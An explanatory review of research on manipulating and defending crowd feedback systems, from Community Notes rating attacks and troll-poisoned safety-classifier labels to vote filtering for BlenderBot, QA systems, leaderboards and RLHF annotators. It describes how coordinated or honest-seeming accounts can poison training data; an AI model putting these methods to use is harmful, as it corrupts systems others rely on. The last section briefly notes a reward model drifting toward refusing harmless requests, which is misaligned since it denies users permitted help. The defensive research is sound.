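In the data up to January 2025, users had given 126.9 million ratings to 1.85 million Community Notes. About 60% of the ratings were "helpful", but only 7.9% of the notes had reached helpful status, and 88.1% still needed more ratings.

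The formula rules out the inverted solution by assuming that greater helpfulness raises every user's predicted rating by the same amount. The model therefore cannot represent a user who consistently prefers bad notes. For the same reason, it treats everyone's judgment as equally reliable after accounting for viewpoint.

### What coordinated raters could do

Bridging makes crude vote-stuffing less effective, since a hundred accounts with the same viewpoint add little to a note's score. But the algorithm estimates each user's viewpoint from past ratings, so an attacker can give accounts different rating histories, making them seem to disagree about most things, and then have all of them support the same note. The algorithm would count this as agreement across viewpoints.

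Selvam and colleagues tested the idea on X's published data. They simulated 100 accounts that each rated 100 existing notes, and the accounts covered most of the range of real users' viewpoints. They then estimated how many more ratings each note would need to cross the threshold. Among notes with at least ten ratings and below-median helpfulness, up to 10.7% needed fewer than ten more. In some cases even a "not helpful" rating would raise a note's score, because the algorithm attributed the rating to a difference in viewpoint and adjusted its other estimates to match.

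These figures describe the core formula alone. X also looks for groups of accounts that rate together and holds some notes back while more ratings arrive, and its team added further protections because of this research. The published data let the researchers find the weakness. An attacker could also use the data to estimate where each account stands, although X delays the release by 48 hours.

*Needs More Ratings* (2026) gives a second estimate by simulating attacks on 10,000 notes that were still awaiting a decision and counting how many of them a group of coordinated accounts could get published under the core algorithm.

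| Accounts available to the attacker | Notes published using new accounts | Notes published using established accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 5 | 2.1% | 4.0% |
| Up to 10 | 32.1% | 18.3% |
| Up to 20 | 69.5% | 66.5% |

The simulation assumed a worst case, in which the attacker could choose which side each new account seemed to be on. Even so, the sharp rise between five and ten accounts shows how little the core formula protects a note with few ratings. *Needs More Ratings* also examined an additional rule that would publish more notes. The loosest version raised the success rate of five new accounts from 2.1% to 7.1%, while a stricter version kept it to 2.5%. Speeding up publication can therefore also help attackers, unless the operator builds in a margin.

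Attackers may also want to keep an accurate note hidden. In *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025) simulated this with "good" raters, who reward notes they find helpful, and "bad" raters, who do not. In the simulation, even a small minority of bad raters could suppress the helpful notes they targeted. Suppression is probably the easier attack, because the note only has to stay below the threshold and most notes never rise above it.

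### Weighting raters by their sensitivity to quality

In April 2026 researchers at Stanford proposed to stop trusting everyone equally. Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026), in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes*, multiply the note's helpfulness by a number *ρ*<sub>u</sub> for each user:

predicted rating = *μ* + *i*<sub>u</sub> + *ρ*<sub>u</sub> × *i*<sub>n</sub> + *f*<sub>u</sub> × *f*<sub>n</sub>.

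A user has a high *ρ*<sub>u</sub>, and more influence, if their ratings rise and fall with the notes' estimated helpfulness after allowing for viewpoint. Someone who always clicks "helpful", votes at random or follows a party line has a low *ρ*<sub>u</sub>. As in the Dawid–Skene method, the algorithm alternates between estimating the notes and estimating the raters. It doesn't allow *ρ*<sub>u</sub> to fall below zero, which again rules out the inverted solution by assumption.

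The researchers found that a simpler plan, giving more weight to users whose ratings the model predicts well, would favor committed partisans. Their ratings are very predictable, so their weight would rise with the strength of their views. On political questions, consistency can be a sign that a rater isn't considering the note's quality at all.

Goyal and colleagues fitted their model to 45 million ratings by 412,381 users on 365,431 notes, from the six months before the 2024 US presidential election. The weights differed only moderately. The median was 1.01, and the least sensitive 1% of users had weights of 0.48 or less. To check that the differences were real, they split each user's ratings into random halves and measured sensitivity in each. The correlation between the halves was 0.89 for users with at least 500 ratings but only 0.33 for those with 20 to 50, the largest group. An operator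 can therefore judge most users much less reliably than its most active ones.

The new model needed 26–40% fewer ratings to match the accuracy of the standard one. But "accuracy" here meant agreement with the same model's later estimate, based on more ratings, so a model that settled quickly on a wrong answer would also score well. The researchers therefore tested the new model on artificial ratings with known note quality. When half the raters were bad, it reduced the error from 0.324 to 0.204.

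The researchers also simulated two kinds of attack on the real data. In the first, they replaced the ratings of between 1,000 and 100,000 active users with partisan, random or uniformly "helpful" ones. When an honest user and a corrupted user were picked at random, the honest one had the higher weight about 96% of the time. But corrupted users still had average weights of about 0.5 to 0.6, so they kept roughly half their influence.

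The second attack was harder to resist. The researchers formed 100 groups of real users with strong partisan leanings and at least 50 past ratings. Each group gave the lowest rating to good notes from the other side. The table shows the average squared change in the attacked notes' scores, in standard deviations.

| Users in each group | Standard model | With quality weights | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
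| 10 | 0.089 | 0.082 | 8.2% |
| 20 | 0.146 | 0.104 | 28.9% |
| 40 | 0.235 | 0.144 | 38.8% |
| 80 | 0.329 | 0.226 | 31.4% |

Squaring the changes makes the reductions look larger than they are. In the best case, with groups of 40, the typical movement fell by about a fifth, from 0.48 to 0.38 standard deviations. The weights weaken a coordinated attack by people with ordinary records, but they don't stop it.

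Goyal and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could rate honestly to build up a high weight and then use it against a few targets. A large enough group could also shift the helpfulness estimates, which the algorithm uses to evaluate every user. New users start with a weight of 1, as in the standard model, which benefits fake accounts. The researchers mention that users could instead start near zero and earn their influence, as in the influence limiter. They expect this to resist manipulation better but slow the judgment of new notes.

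Another proposal, *Credibility Governance* (He, Feng and colleagues, 2026), gives raters more credibility when support grows for a position they backed, especially if they backed it before others did. It also discounts sudden surges of support from raters with low credibility. The researchers simulated 100 agents run by language models, which voted over 30 rounds on which of two scientific theories deserved resources. Seventy of the agents started out favoring the theory that the researchers had designated as false. The group moved towards the true theory faster under this system than under equal voting or voting weighted by each agent's stake.

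Besides the votes, the agents saw a noisy measure of each theory's actual progress, and ten of them believed in the true theory from the start and rarely changed their minds. The result therefore does not show that a mistaken majority can correct itself through votes alone. When the noise was extreme, every voting system did about as well as chance. He and colleagues tested several kinds of attacker, but did not test attackers that imitate honest agents to gain credibility or groups that collude or take bribes.

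## BlenderBot 3 and users who mislabel on purpose

Community Notes can compare raters because many people rate the same note, but a chatbot's operator usually can't, because only one user sees each reply. The same user may vote many times, though, and someone who lies once may well lie again. Meta researchers tested whether this makes false labels easier to find. Their data included conversations with BlenderBot 3, a 175-billion-parameter chatbot that Meta opened to US adults in August 2022. Users could give each reply a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. *BlenderBot 3* (2022) describes a plan to keep improving the model by retraining it on such data in large batches, which leaves time to check the votes first.

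### Helpers and trolls

Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, built a test called SafetyMix, in which a classifier learns to sort chat messages into safe and unsafe using labels from both honest "helpers" and malicious "trolls". The messages came from a collection of 30,000 that crowdworkers had written for earlier research. Half were ordinary, and half were deliberately difficult, such as insults that contain no rude words. The researchers already had reliable labels, so they could add false ones and measure the damage.

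Each simulated user supplied about ten labeled messages. The training set had only 200 messages from roughly 20 users, half of whom were trolls. The researchers kept the set small because the task would otherwise have been too easy. They tested the finished classifier on 900 safe and 100 unsafe messages, giving the two groups equal weight. A classifier that called everything safe would therefore have an error rate of 50%, not 10%.

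| User | Messages | Labels |
|---|---|---|
| Helper | Ordinary, safe and unsafe | Correct |
| Ordinary troll | Ordinary, safe and unsafe | Flips 80% |
| Master troll | Difficult, safe and unsafe | Flips 80% |
| Lazy troll | Ordinary, safe and unsafe | Picks 80% at random |
| Safe troll | Ordinary and difficult, safe and unsafe | Always "safe" |
| Unsafe troll | Ordinary and difficult, safe and unsafe | Always "unsafe" |
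| Gaslight troll | Difficult, unsafe only | Always "safe" |

These trolls supply the messages as well as the labels, so they can control the content as a spammer does, which someone who only votes on a chatbot's replies can't do.

### Checking labels and checking users

Most of the defences use cross-validation, which checks each label against the rest of the data:

1. Split the training messages into several equal parts.
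2. Set one part aside, train a classifier on the others, and use it to predict the labels of the part set aside.
3. Repeat this for each part, so that every message gets a prediction from a classifier that never saw its label.
4. Compare the predictions with the users' labels.

Per-example removal discards every label that disagrees with the prediction. Per-user removal discards all labels from users whose labels disagree too often. The combined method removes the worst users, then the suspicious labels from those who remain. All three methods train the final classifier on the remaining data.

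Ju and colleagues also designed a softer method that judges each label partly by its own plausibility and partly by the user's record. Let *p* be the predicted probability that a message is unsafe. The label's plausibility *f* is *p* if the user marked the message unsafe, and 1 − *p* if the user marked it safe. The label's score is

score = *α* × *f* + (1 − *α*) × *g*,

where *g* is the average plausibility of the same user's other labels, and *α* is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much the label itself counts. The operator discards labels that score below a cut-off.

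Suppose a helper and a part-time troll each label ten messages, including the same subtle insult. The classifier gives the insult only a 30% chance of being unsafe, so the helper's correct "unsafe" label has a plausibility of 0.3 and the troll's false "safe" label has a plausibility of 0.7. The helper's other nine labels are correct and have a plausibility of 0.9 each. Of the troll's other nine, seven are false at 0.1 each and two are correct at 0.9 each, for an average of (7 × 0.1 + 2 × 0.9) / 9 = 0.28. With *α* = 0.5, the scores are as follows.

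| Label | Plausibility | Average of the user's other labels | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helper marks the insult unsafe (correct) | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Each of the helper's other labels (correct) | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| Troll marks the insult safe (false) | 0.70 | 0.28 | 0.49 |
| Each of the troll's other false labels | 0.10 | 0.34 | 0.22 |
| Each of the troll's correct labels | 0.90 | 0.26 | 0.58 |

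A cut-off of 0.55 keeps all the correct labels and discards all the false ones. Per-example removal would keep the troll's label for the insult and discard the helper's. Per-user removal, with a limit of 50% disagreement, would label the insult correctly but lose the troll's two correct labels. But the example makes the soft score look better than it would in practice, because a real operator doesn't know the right labels and has to choose *α* and the cut-off by trial and error.

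### How well the defences worked

The table shows the final classifier's error rate for each mix of users. "Perfect removal" means that the researchers used the known correct labels to remove the trolls' bad data.

| Users | Standard training | Per-example removal | Per-user removal | Combined method | Soft score | Perfect removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpers only | 4% | 5% | 6% | 5% | 4% | 4% |
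| Half ordinary trolls | 31% | 19% | 23% | 12% | 15% | 8% |
| Half master trolls | 29% | 18% | 23% | 11% | 14% | 5% |
| Half safe trolls | 21% | 20% | 20% | 10% | 17% | 6% |
| Half unsafe trolls | 22% | 21% | 21% | 10% | 21% | 5% |
| Half lazy trolls | 16% | 8% | 13% | 8% | 9% | 6% |
| Half gaslight trolls | 21% | 31% | 38% | 28% | 30% | 5% |

Ordinary trolls made about 40% of all the training labels false, and the error rate of standard training rose from 4% to 31%. The combined method reduced it to 12%. Even perfect removal left an error rate of 8%, because the classifier then had fewer messages to learn from.

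Ju and colleagues conclude that methods which consider the user's record work best, but the record was useful mainly in combination with a check of the individual label. Per-user removal on its own did worse against ordinary trolls than checking each label separately, because it also threw away the trolls' correct labels. The soft score did little against trolls who always gave the same label. It caught only 6% of the safe trolls' false labels, probably because these trolls labelled safe messages correctly and so had fairly good records.

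The combined method caught 83% of the ordinary trolls' bad examples, but only 54% of the examples it discarded were bad. Losing the good examples was worth it when 40% of the labels were false. When all the users were helpers, the method made the classifier slightly worse, so an operator with mostly honest users might gain little from it.

### Why gaslight trolls defeated the filters

Cross-validation can expose a false label if the training data contains enough similar messages with correct labels. Gaslight trolls submit only difficult unsafe messages, while the helpers in SafetyMix submit only ordinary ones, so the training data contains many subtle insults marked safe and none marked unsafe. The classifier learns to label such insults safe, and may then reject some of the helpers' correct "unsafe" labels. Per-example removal caught only 12% of the gaslight trolls' labels, and 71% of the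 labels it discarded were honest. This helps explain why the error rate rose from 21% to 31%.

Per-user removal gave a more puzzling result. It caught 63% of the gaslight labels and discarded no honest ones, yet it had the highest error rate of all, at 38%. Ju and colleagues suggest that the difficulty of the messages and the one-sided labels may both have contributed, but this doesn't explain why removing most of the false labels was worse than removing none. One possible cause is that the filter failed to correct false labels in the separate set of only 24 messages that the researchers used to decide when to stop training.

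Of the six defences that Ju and colleagues tried, only one left the error rate here no worse than with no defence, at 21%. It keeps all the data and trains the classifier on a blend of the user's label and the classifier's own current prediction. To do better, an operator would probably need trustworthy labels for some difficult messages, to counteract the trolls' labels.

### Real conversations and real votes

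Ju and colleagues also tested the idea on 527 messages that users sent to BlenderBot 3 in 81 conversations. Three crowdworkers judged whether each message was a good response, and the majority verdict counted as the correct label. In the larger set of conversations these came from, crowdworkers rated 31% of users' messages as poor quality, and 42% of those as rude or inappropriate. An existing safety classifier scored each message, and the soft method averaged that score with the scores of the same user's other messages. For various values of *α*, this identified the bad messages more accurately than scoring each one separately.

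But this test did not involve votes. It suggests that people who send bad messages tend to do so repeatedly, which is different from voting dishonestly. Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023) studied the votes themselves in *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, while training a successor, BlenderBot 3x. They classed about a quarter of 227,000 conversations as adversarial because a safety filter had flagged more than 5% of the messages in each. Even in those conversations, crowdworkers judged 81% of the replies that users had given a thumbs-up to be good, compared with 77% of the replies without a vote. Many abusive users apparently voted honestly, so discarding every abusive user's votes would lose useful feedback.

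Thumbs-down votes were less clear. Users who gave one could choose a reason, such as "off topic" or "nonsensical". Crowdworkers rated 38% of the "off topic" replies and 53% of the "nonsensical" ones as good. The average across all reasons, weighted by how often users chose each one, is about 49%. Some users may have voted carelessly or maliciously, but others may have wanted something from the conversation that the crowdworkers didn't expect.

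Xu and colleagues then trained reward models to predict whether a reply was good, and tested per-user removal on 94,428 real votes.

| Training data | Reward model accuracy |
|---|---|
| Users' votes | 80.7% |
| Users' votes after per-user removal | 82.0% |
| 22,928 crowdworker labels | 88.8% |
| Crowdworker labels and filtered votes | 89.2% |

Filtering the votes improved accuracy by 1.3 percentage points, while replacing them with about a quarter as many crowdworker labels improved it by 8.1 points. The comparison favors the crowdworkers, because crowdworkers also decided the right answers in the test. Still, adding the filtered votes to the crowdworker labels improved accuracy by only 0.4 points.

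The votes were more useful for training a reward model than for training the chatbot directly. In experiments with a smaller, 3-billion-parameter chatbot, direct training on the votes raised the share of replies that the main reward model rated as good from 83.3% to 85.1%. When the researchers instead trained a reward model on users' votes and used it to label all the chatbot's past replies, the share rose to 89.5%. This may have helped by extending sparse feedback to replies that nobody had voted on and by correcting some of the wrong votes.

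### Consistent trolls and random ones

Per-user filtering throws away a troll's labels, but those labels can be useful if the troll lies consistently. Ilagan (2023), in *Learning to love diligent trolls*, simulated 50 users labelling 200 messages, with five randomly chosen users per message. A statistical method similar to Dawid and Skene's then estimated each user's flip rates and sorted the messages into two groups. Ilagan could not tell from the votes which group was safe, and assumed it was the larger one. The method can work even when most users are trolls because this assumption is about the messages, not the users.

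In the simulations, "diligent" trolls flipped labels and "lazy" ones chose them at random. When 90% of users were diligent trolls who flipped 95% of their labels, the method recovered the correct labels with high accuracy and always beat a majority vote. When 90% were lazy trolls who chose 95% of their labels at random, the method was very inaccurate and sometimes did worse than the majority vote.

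The diligent trolls' labels are useful once reversed, but a user who chooses 95% of their labels at random is right only 52.5% of the time. With 45 such users out of 50, about 58% of the messages would get no label from a helper.

The method requires each user to label about 20 messages, some of which may come from other people's private conversations. The statistical model can't include users who always give the same label, so the operator would have to drop SafetyMix's safe and unsafe trolls. The method also assumes that most messages are safe, which could be false if trolls can flood the system with unsafe ones. Ilagan did not compare the method directly with cross-validation because of limited computing resources. The simulated trolls also behaved the same way towards every message, whereas a real attacker could label most messages honestly and lie about a single topic.

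### When each item gets one vote

When each item gets only one vote, the operator can't compare users with one another but can compare them with the system they are correcting. Lockhart, Assefa and colleagues (2020), in *Some people aren't worth listening to*, studied this case at the bank J.P. Morgan. They simulated a document classifier that learns from its users' corrections. Each user's trust score is the share of their labels that match the classifier's. At each round of retraining, the classifier learns only from users whose score is above a cut-off, such as the average.

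In a group of five users, one who answered at random did little damage even without a filter. One who consistently confused the categories, for example by filing medical messages under computer graphics, did much more. The filter reduced this damage immediately, and on a set of Reuters news articles it did as well as a system given each user's reliability from the start. So consistent errors are especially harmful when an operator trains on unfiltered single votes, but Ilagan's results show that they are also easier to correct when several people label each item.

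The weakness of this approach is that the classifier rates the users who are supposed to correct it. In some runs, its early mistakes probably led it to disagree with reliable users, whose trust scores then fell below the average. It stopped learning from their corrections and could keep making the same mistakes. Occasionally it did worse than a classifier that treated every user as reliable, even though the researchers had started it off with a batch of correct labels.

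Silence is also hard to interpret, because users who don't respond may agree with the classifier or may just be busy. *SURF* (Lockhart, Assefa and colleagues, 2020) estimates how often each user is too busy to respond and treats the classifier as one more fallible voter. In simulations with images of handwritten digits, the method generally remained accurate as users became busier, while standard methods got worse. However, it did poorly when users made many more mistakes than the classifier, and it again needed several users for each item.

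An attacker who knows about a filter can also try to look like an honest user. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) examined Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks language models by users' votes. In simulations, a check of voting records caught crude manipulators but missed those who voted like ordinary users except when the model they were targeting was involved.

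### Per-user filtering for language models

Most of these experiments used small, old classifiers. The one in SafetyMix had 128 million parameters, and Lockhart and colleagues' document classifier relied on simple word statistics. A current language model would probably recognize many of the insults that the SafetyMix classifier missed, so the exact error rates may not apply to newer models. Researchers have since tested similar methods on feedback for language models, but they have concentrated on careless or inconsistent people rather than trolls.

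Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, propose showing users two answers to the same question, one from a stronger model and one from a weaker model. A user who pays attention should prefer the stronger model's answer more often than one who clicks at random. If fully attentive users choose the stronger model with probability *m*, a user with attentiveness *η* chooses it with probability

0.5 + *η* × (*m* − 0.5).

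If *m* is 0.7, for example, a user who chooses the stronger model 60% of the time has an attentiveness of 0.5. The operator trains only on votes from users whose attentiveness is above a chosen level. Cai and Li report that this filtering improved the resulting language model.

The votes alone can't determine both *η* and *m*. A user who chooses the stronger model 60% of the time could be fully attentive, if *m* is 0.6, or very inattentive (*η* = 0.2), if *m* is 1. Cai and Li therefore suggest estimating *m* from a few dozen comparisons judged by experts, which serve as a small trusted reference. Short voting records can also mislead. If *m* is 0.7, someone who clicks at random has a 17% chance of choosing the stronger model at least seven times out of ten, which would make them look fully attentive. The formula doesn't allow *η* to be negative, so it can't represent a saboteur who tends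 to vote for worse answers.

In *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) give more weight to reliable annotators instead of removing the others. They used 10,461 comparisons by 227 annotators and estimated each person's reliability with a version of the Dawid–Skene method. They then dropped pairs of answers that seemed equally good and trained less on pairs on which reliable annotators disagreed. With Direct Preference Optimization on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the win rate against an older GPT-4 model on difficult questions rose from 43.7% to 46.6%. On a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, it fell from 78.2% to 77.1%, although the model improved slightly on a second test.

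Knowing who was reliable may explain only part of the gains. The method also improved most results on a second dataset that didn't identify the annotators, where the researchers used each rating's position in the list instead. On both datasets, it treated far more pairs as ties than a simple vote count did, so leaving out doubtful comparisons may account for some of the benefit. Most of the people with the lowest reliability scores had labelled very few comparisons, which suggests that an operator should be cautious about rejecting users who have given few labels.

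Filtering can also change which opinions a model learns. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) removed the least consistent annotators from ratings of how harmful prompts were. This reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of the prompts and shifted the average rating by 13 points on a 100-point scale. Some of these annotators may have had no settled opinion, and Ghafouri and colleagues argue that answers given without one should count for less. But they warn that people can interpret a word like "helpful" differently, which a consistency check doesn't detect.

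Distinguishing an honest minority from an organized attack is even harder. *Why Distributed LLM Post-Training and Decentralized Alignment Are Now Essential* (2026) gives the example of a community that genuinely distrusts medical institutions and an attacker who spreads medical misinformation. Both could push a model in the same direction during training, and the paper argues that no existing method can tell them apart. One of its suggestions is to reject updates that differ too much from those of a small group of trusted participants. This would make attacks harder but could exclude the community's honest votes.

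## Question-answering systems that learn from right-or-wrong clicks

BlenderBot's users mostly judged whether a reply suited the conversation, which they could see for themselves. People who ask a factual question usually don't know the answer, so they may click "correct" only because the answer sounded plausible. Researchers have had very different results with such clicks, depending partly on whether users could check the answer.

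### Feedback-weighted learning

Campos, Cho and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Conversational Question Answering Systems after Deployment using Feedback-Weighted Learning*, worked out how a system could learn from clicks alone. Their system looks for the answer to a question in a passage of text, and the user marks the result correct or incorrect. An "incorrect" click doesn't supply the right answer, so the system has to try several answers to the same question:

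1. Draw several answers at random. In 97% of draws, use the probabilities that the model currently gives to the possible answers, and in the rest treat all answers as equally likely.
2. Collect a click on each answer drawn.
3. Give each answer the weight e<sup>*β*</sup>/*q* if the user marked it correct and e<sup>−*β*</sup>/*q* if not. Here *q* is the answer's chance of selection in step 1, and *β* sets how much the click counts.
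4. Divide each weight by the sum of the weights, and train the model to make each answer more likely in proportion to its share.

Dividing by *q*, a technique called importance sampling, compensates for the system showing some answers much more often than others. Campos and colleagues set *β* to 76, which shifts practically all the weight from answers marked incorrect to one marked correct. The table shows the calculation for an invented question with three sampled answers, of which only B is right.

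| Answer | Chance of selection | Share if all clicks are accurate | Share if a user wrongly rejects B | Share if a user wrongly approves A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (wrong) | 0.6 | 0% | 11% | 33% |
| B (right) | 0.3 | 100% | 22% | 67% |
| C (wrong) | 0.1 | 0% | 67% | 0% |

One false rejection of B leaves no approved answer. The shares must still add up to 100%, so most of the training favors C, a wrong answer that the model had given a low probability.

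The experiments included no such mistakes. Campos and colleagues trained an initial system on a tenth of a dataset and simulated clicks on the rest from the known answers. They also tried the system on new subjects. The scores below are F1, which measures how well the words of the system's answers match the reference answers, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Questions | Initial system | After simulated clicks | After training on the correct answers |
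|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 49.0 | 53.1 | 55.1 |
| Cooking | 39.8 | 49.7 | 50.6 |
| Movies | 40.9 | 47.3 | 46.8 |
| Travel | 35.6 | 47.2 | 47.1 |

On the new subjects, training with accurate clicks therefore worked almost as well as training with correct answers, but it required many clicks. For the Wikipedia questions, the method sampled 50 answers per question in each of three training rounds, for a total of 150 clicks per question. Campos and colleagues acknowledge that a real service would need many users to ask the same question, and that false clicks could harm the system. A later simulation in *Multi-Source Test-Time Adaptation as Dueling Bandits for Extractive Question Answering* (2023) added errors by randomly changing a set share of users' preferences.

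### Nine rounds with real people

In *Continually Improving Extractive QA via Human Feedback*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2023) replaced the simulated users with paid crowdworkers. Each worker chose a topic and asked a question without knowing the answer. The system highlighted an answer in a Wikipedia paragraph or reported that the paragraph didn't contain one. The worker could then read the paragraph and click "correct", "partially correct" or "wrong".

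After about 200 interactions, the researchers retrained the system and deployed it again. They converted each click into one reward for deciding whether the question was answerable and another for choosing which words to highlight.

| Decision | "Correct" | "Partially correct" | "Wrong" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question is unanswerable | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Question is answerable | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| These words are the answer | 1 | 0.5 | −0.1 |

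If a worker rejects a highlighted answer, the question may still be answerable, so the model's decision to treat it as answerable gets a reward of 0. Training takes smaller steps for decisions that the updated model has become less likely to make.

Over nine rounds and 1,831 interactions, the share of "correct" clicks rose from 48% to 69%, and F1 on separate test questions rose from 39 to 67. Performance dipped temporarily in round 3 and rounds 5 to 7. To check that the workers hadn't learned to ask easier questions, Gao and colleagues brought back the original model in the last round, and it again got 48% "correct" clicks.

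About 23 of the 27 points came from questions that the paragraph could not answer. The initial system classified only 5.5% of questions as unanswerable, although the true share was 35–40%. One round of feedback raised its score on unanswerable questions from 12.5 to 64. On answerable questions, the score rose only from 55 to 62 over the whole experiment.

Frequent retraining helped because each new version made different mistakes for workers to mark. A model trained once on about 800 clicks reached an F1 of 57, while one trained on a similar number over four rounds reached 64.

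In a sample of 100 interactions from the first round, 18% of the clicks were wrong. The system still improved, but Gao and colleagues did not measure how much better it would have done with accurate clicks. The reward values probably limited some of the damage, because wrongly rejecting a highlighted answer has a tenth of the weight of wrongly approving one. However, a wrong click on an "unanswerable" verdict counts fully in either direction. The researchers removed workers who were obviously uncooperative, such as those who always asked the same question, but had no defence against deliberate sabotage.

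### Ratings that carried little information

An earlier study at eBay showed how badly learning from ratings can go. In *Can Neural Machine Translation be Improved with User Feedback?*, Kreutzer, Khadivi and colleagues (2018) used customers' star ratings of eBay's Spanish translations of English product titles. Customers could see the original by hovering over the title, but eBay didn't tell them what the stars meant. The researchers suspected that some were rating the product, its picture or their shopping experience rather than the translation.

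The data covered 69,412 titles, half of them rated five stars. When three bilingual experts re-rated 1,000 of the titles, their ratings did not correlate with the customers' (−0.05). The experts also agreed little with one another, so the task was hard. The table shows the results of training a translation model on the data. BLEU measures how closely translations match human ones.

| Training | BLEU |
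|---|---|
| Initial model | 28.4 |
| Learning from the star ratings | 28.2 |
| The same, with the ratings shuffled | 28.2 |
| Imitating only the five-star translations | 34.4 |
| Imitating a random sample of the same size | 34.2 |
| Imitating all the translations | 34.5 |

The model improved because it was trained on many translated product titles, and the ratings added almost nothing. Without the random sample, the five-star filter would have looked like a success.

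Clicks on search results were more useful. When a customer searched in Spanish and clicked on a translated title, Kreutzer and colleagues rewarded the model for using the customer's search words. The share of search words that appeared in its translations rose to 68%, compared with 63% for the best models without this reward. These customers were trying to find a product, so they had a reason to choose carefully.

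Another system, the chat assistant *Evorus* (Huang, Chang and Bigham, 2018), had too few negative votes. Crowdworkers and simple chatbots proposed replies, and the workers voted on which to send. To save labor, the researchers trained an automatic voter on 1,682 up-voted and 674 down-voted replies. Its up-vote predictions were right 74% of the time, hardly better than the 71% it would have achieved by always predicting an up-vote, and it recognized only 13% of the down-voted replies.

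The deployed version could therefore only approve replies, and only when its confidence was at least 0.7. At first, each reply it approved also needed a vote from at least one person. Workers cast 14% fewer votes per message than when they ran the assistant alone, and raters found the conversations about as good. But when a chatbot's reply needed only one human vote, the most successful chatbot picked stock phrases such as "Thanks" at random. Workers approved 42% of its suggestions, so a system that learned only from such approvals could easily come to give bland replies.

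### Ranking users at Amazon

In *Accurate Training of Web-based Question Answering Systems with Feedback from Ranked Users*, Amazon researchers Wang, Lauriola and Moschitti (2023) tried to find the more reliable voters. They collected 16 million answers with votes from users of a virtual assistant, excluding users who had voted on fewer than four answers. They argued that simulations with random errors were unrealistic because real errors depend on the user and the question. For example, some people approve a wrong answer because it's funny.

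Their method compares each vote with a score from a model already trained to recognize correct answers. The score *r* ranges from −1 (wrong) to 1 (right), and the vote *f* is −1 (reject) or 1 (approve). A user's reliability is the average of *r* × *f* over all their votes. Suppose four answers have scores of 0.9, 0.8, −0.7 and −0.2. A user who approves the first two and rejects the others has a reliability of (0.9 + 0.8 + 0.7 + 0.2)/4 = 0.65. A user who approves all four has a reliability of (0.9 + 0.8 − 0.7 − 0.2)/4 = 0.20.

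The researchers ranked the users and kept the top tenth of the data. They also tried ranking users by how closely their votes matched other people's on similar questions. Experts then checked samples of 200 votes. On a scale where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement, the experts' agreement was 0.49 with random votes, 0.73 with votes from the top of the first ranking, and 0.53 with votes from the top of the second.

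The model trained on the votes in the second of three stages. The first stage used 20 million labelled question–answer pairs, and the last used WikiQA, a small expert-labelled collection. The table shows how often the model's first choice was correct on WikiQA test questions.

| Votes used in the middle stage | Before the last stage | After the last stage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.1% | 84.4% |
| All votes | 80.4% | 86.1% |
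| A random tenth | 78.2% | 85.9% |
| Top tenth by agreement with the model | 81.3% | 87.0% |
| Top tenth by agreement with other users | 79.8% | 84.6% |

Ranking users by their agreement with the model improved accuracy by 0.9 percentage points over treating all users alike, with a tenth of the data. WikiQA is small, so the difference may be only a few questions. Before the last stage, training on votes made the model worse in every case, so the expert labels were evidently needed to get any benefit from the votes.

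The method has the same weakness as Lockhart and colleagues' trust scores, because both use a model to judge the credibility of the people correcting it. Wang and colleagues warn that the method favors votes on easy questions, where the model is already confident and has the least to learn. An attacker could exploit this by voting honestly on nine answers with a score of 0.9 and lying about a tenth answer with the same score. The attacker's reliability would be (9 × 0.9 − 0.9)/10 = 0.72, higher than the careful user's in the example above.

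### Malicious visitors to a simulated museum

In *Catch Them If You Can*, a master's thesis at the Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam, Galinkin simulated an attack on a system that answers museum visitors' questions about Rembrandt's *The Anatomy Lesson of Dr. Nicolaes Tulp*. The system chose from 554 stored answers, and visitors could like or dislike its choice. Each simulated day, 200 visitors asked roughly ten questions each, and the system retrained overnight.

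Honest visitors voted correctly 82% of the time, which happens to match the error rate in Gao and colleagues' sample. Malicious visitors tried to vote the wrong way and succeeded 82% of the time. The middle column follows from these rates.

| Malicious visitors | Wrong votes | Effect on the system |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 24% | Kept improving |
| 20–30% | 31–37% | Roughly stood still |
| More than 30% | More than 37% | Got worse |
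| 60% | 56% | Accuracy halved in two weeks |

The damage began well before most votes were wrong. A likely reason is that once a question–answer pair had more dislikes than likes, the system permanently removed it from the training data. When a pair had only a few votes, a short run of wrong ones was enough to remove it. Answers to rarely asked questions got worse in every simulation.

Early attacks did the most harm because the system had not yet collected many honest votes. A day on which 60% of visitors were malicious reduced accuracy by 7% at the start, 2.7% on day 3 and 1.4% on day 12. At the end of the two weeks, a system that had been through such a day was still less accurate than an otherwise identical one.

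Galinkin discusses several defences but does not test them. The museum could delete all votes from a suspicious day, which would also remove honest ones. It could exclude visitors who often disagreed with the majority, but this carries the same risks to honest people as Jagabathula and colleagues' penalties for disagreement. Requiring accounts would make it harder for one attacker to pose as many visitors, but it would discourage honest people from taking part, and a banned attacker could open another account.

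### Filtering user logs in 2026

Developers now often learn from what users write next, such as a complaint or a correction, because language models can interpret it. *WildReward* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to sort follow-up messages from real chats by how satisfied the user seemed. In a sample of 10,000, 82% expressed no clear opinion, 17% were negative and 1% were positive. The researchers told the model to choose "neutral" when the evidence was weak, and later discarded those that remained neutral. This left 186,000 examples for training a reward model.

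A second check looked for users who had complained when a chatbot rightly refused a request. It corrected only 572 examples, about 0.3% of the final data. A 4-billion-parameter reward model preferred a proper refusal in 90.4% of test cases with this correction and 28.5% without it. But the correction also made the model more likely to favor refusing harmless requests. Peng and colleagues also found that, for the same amount of data, feedback from more users produced better reward models.

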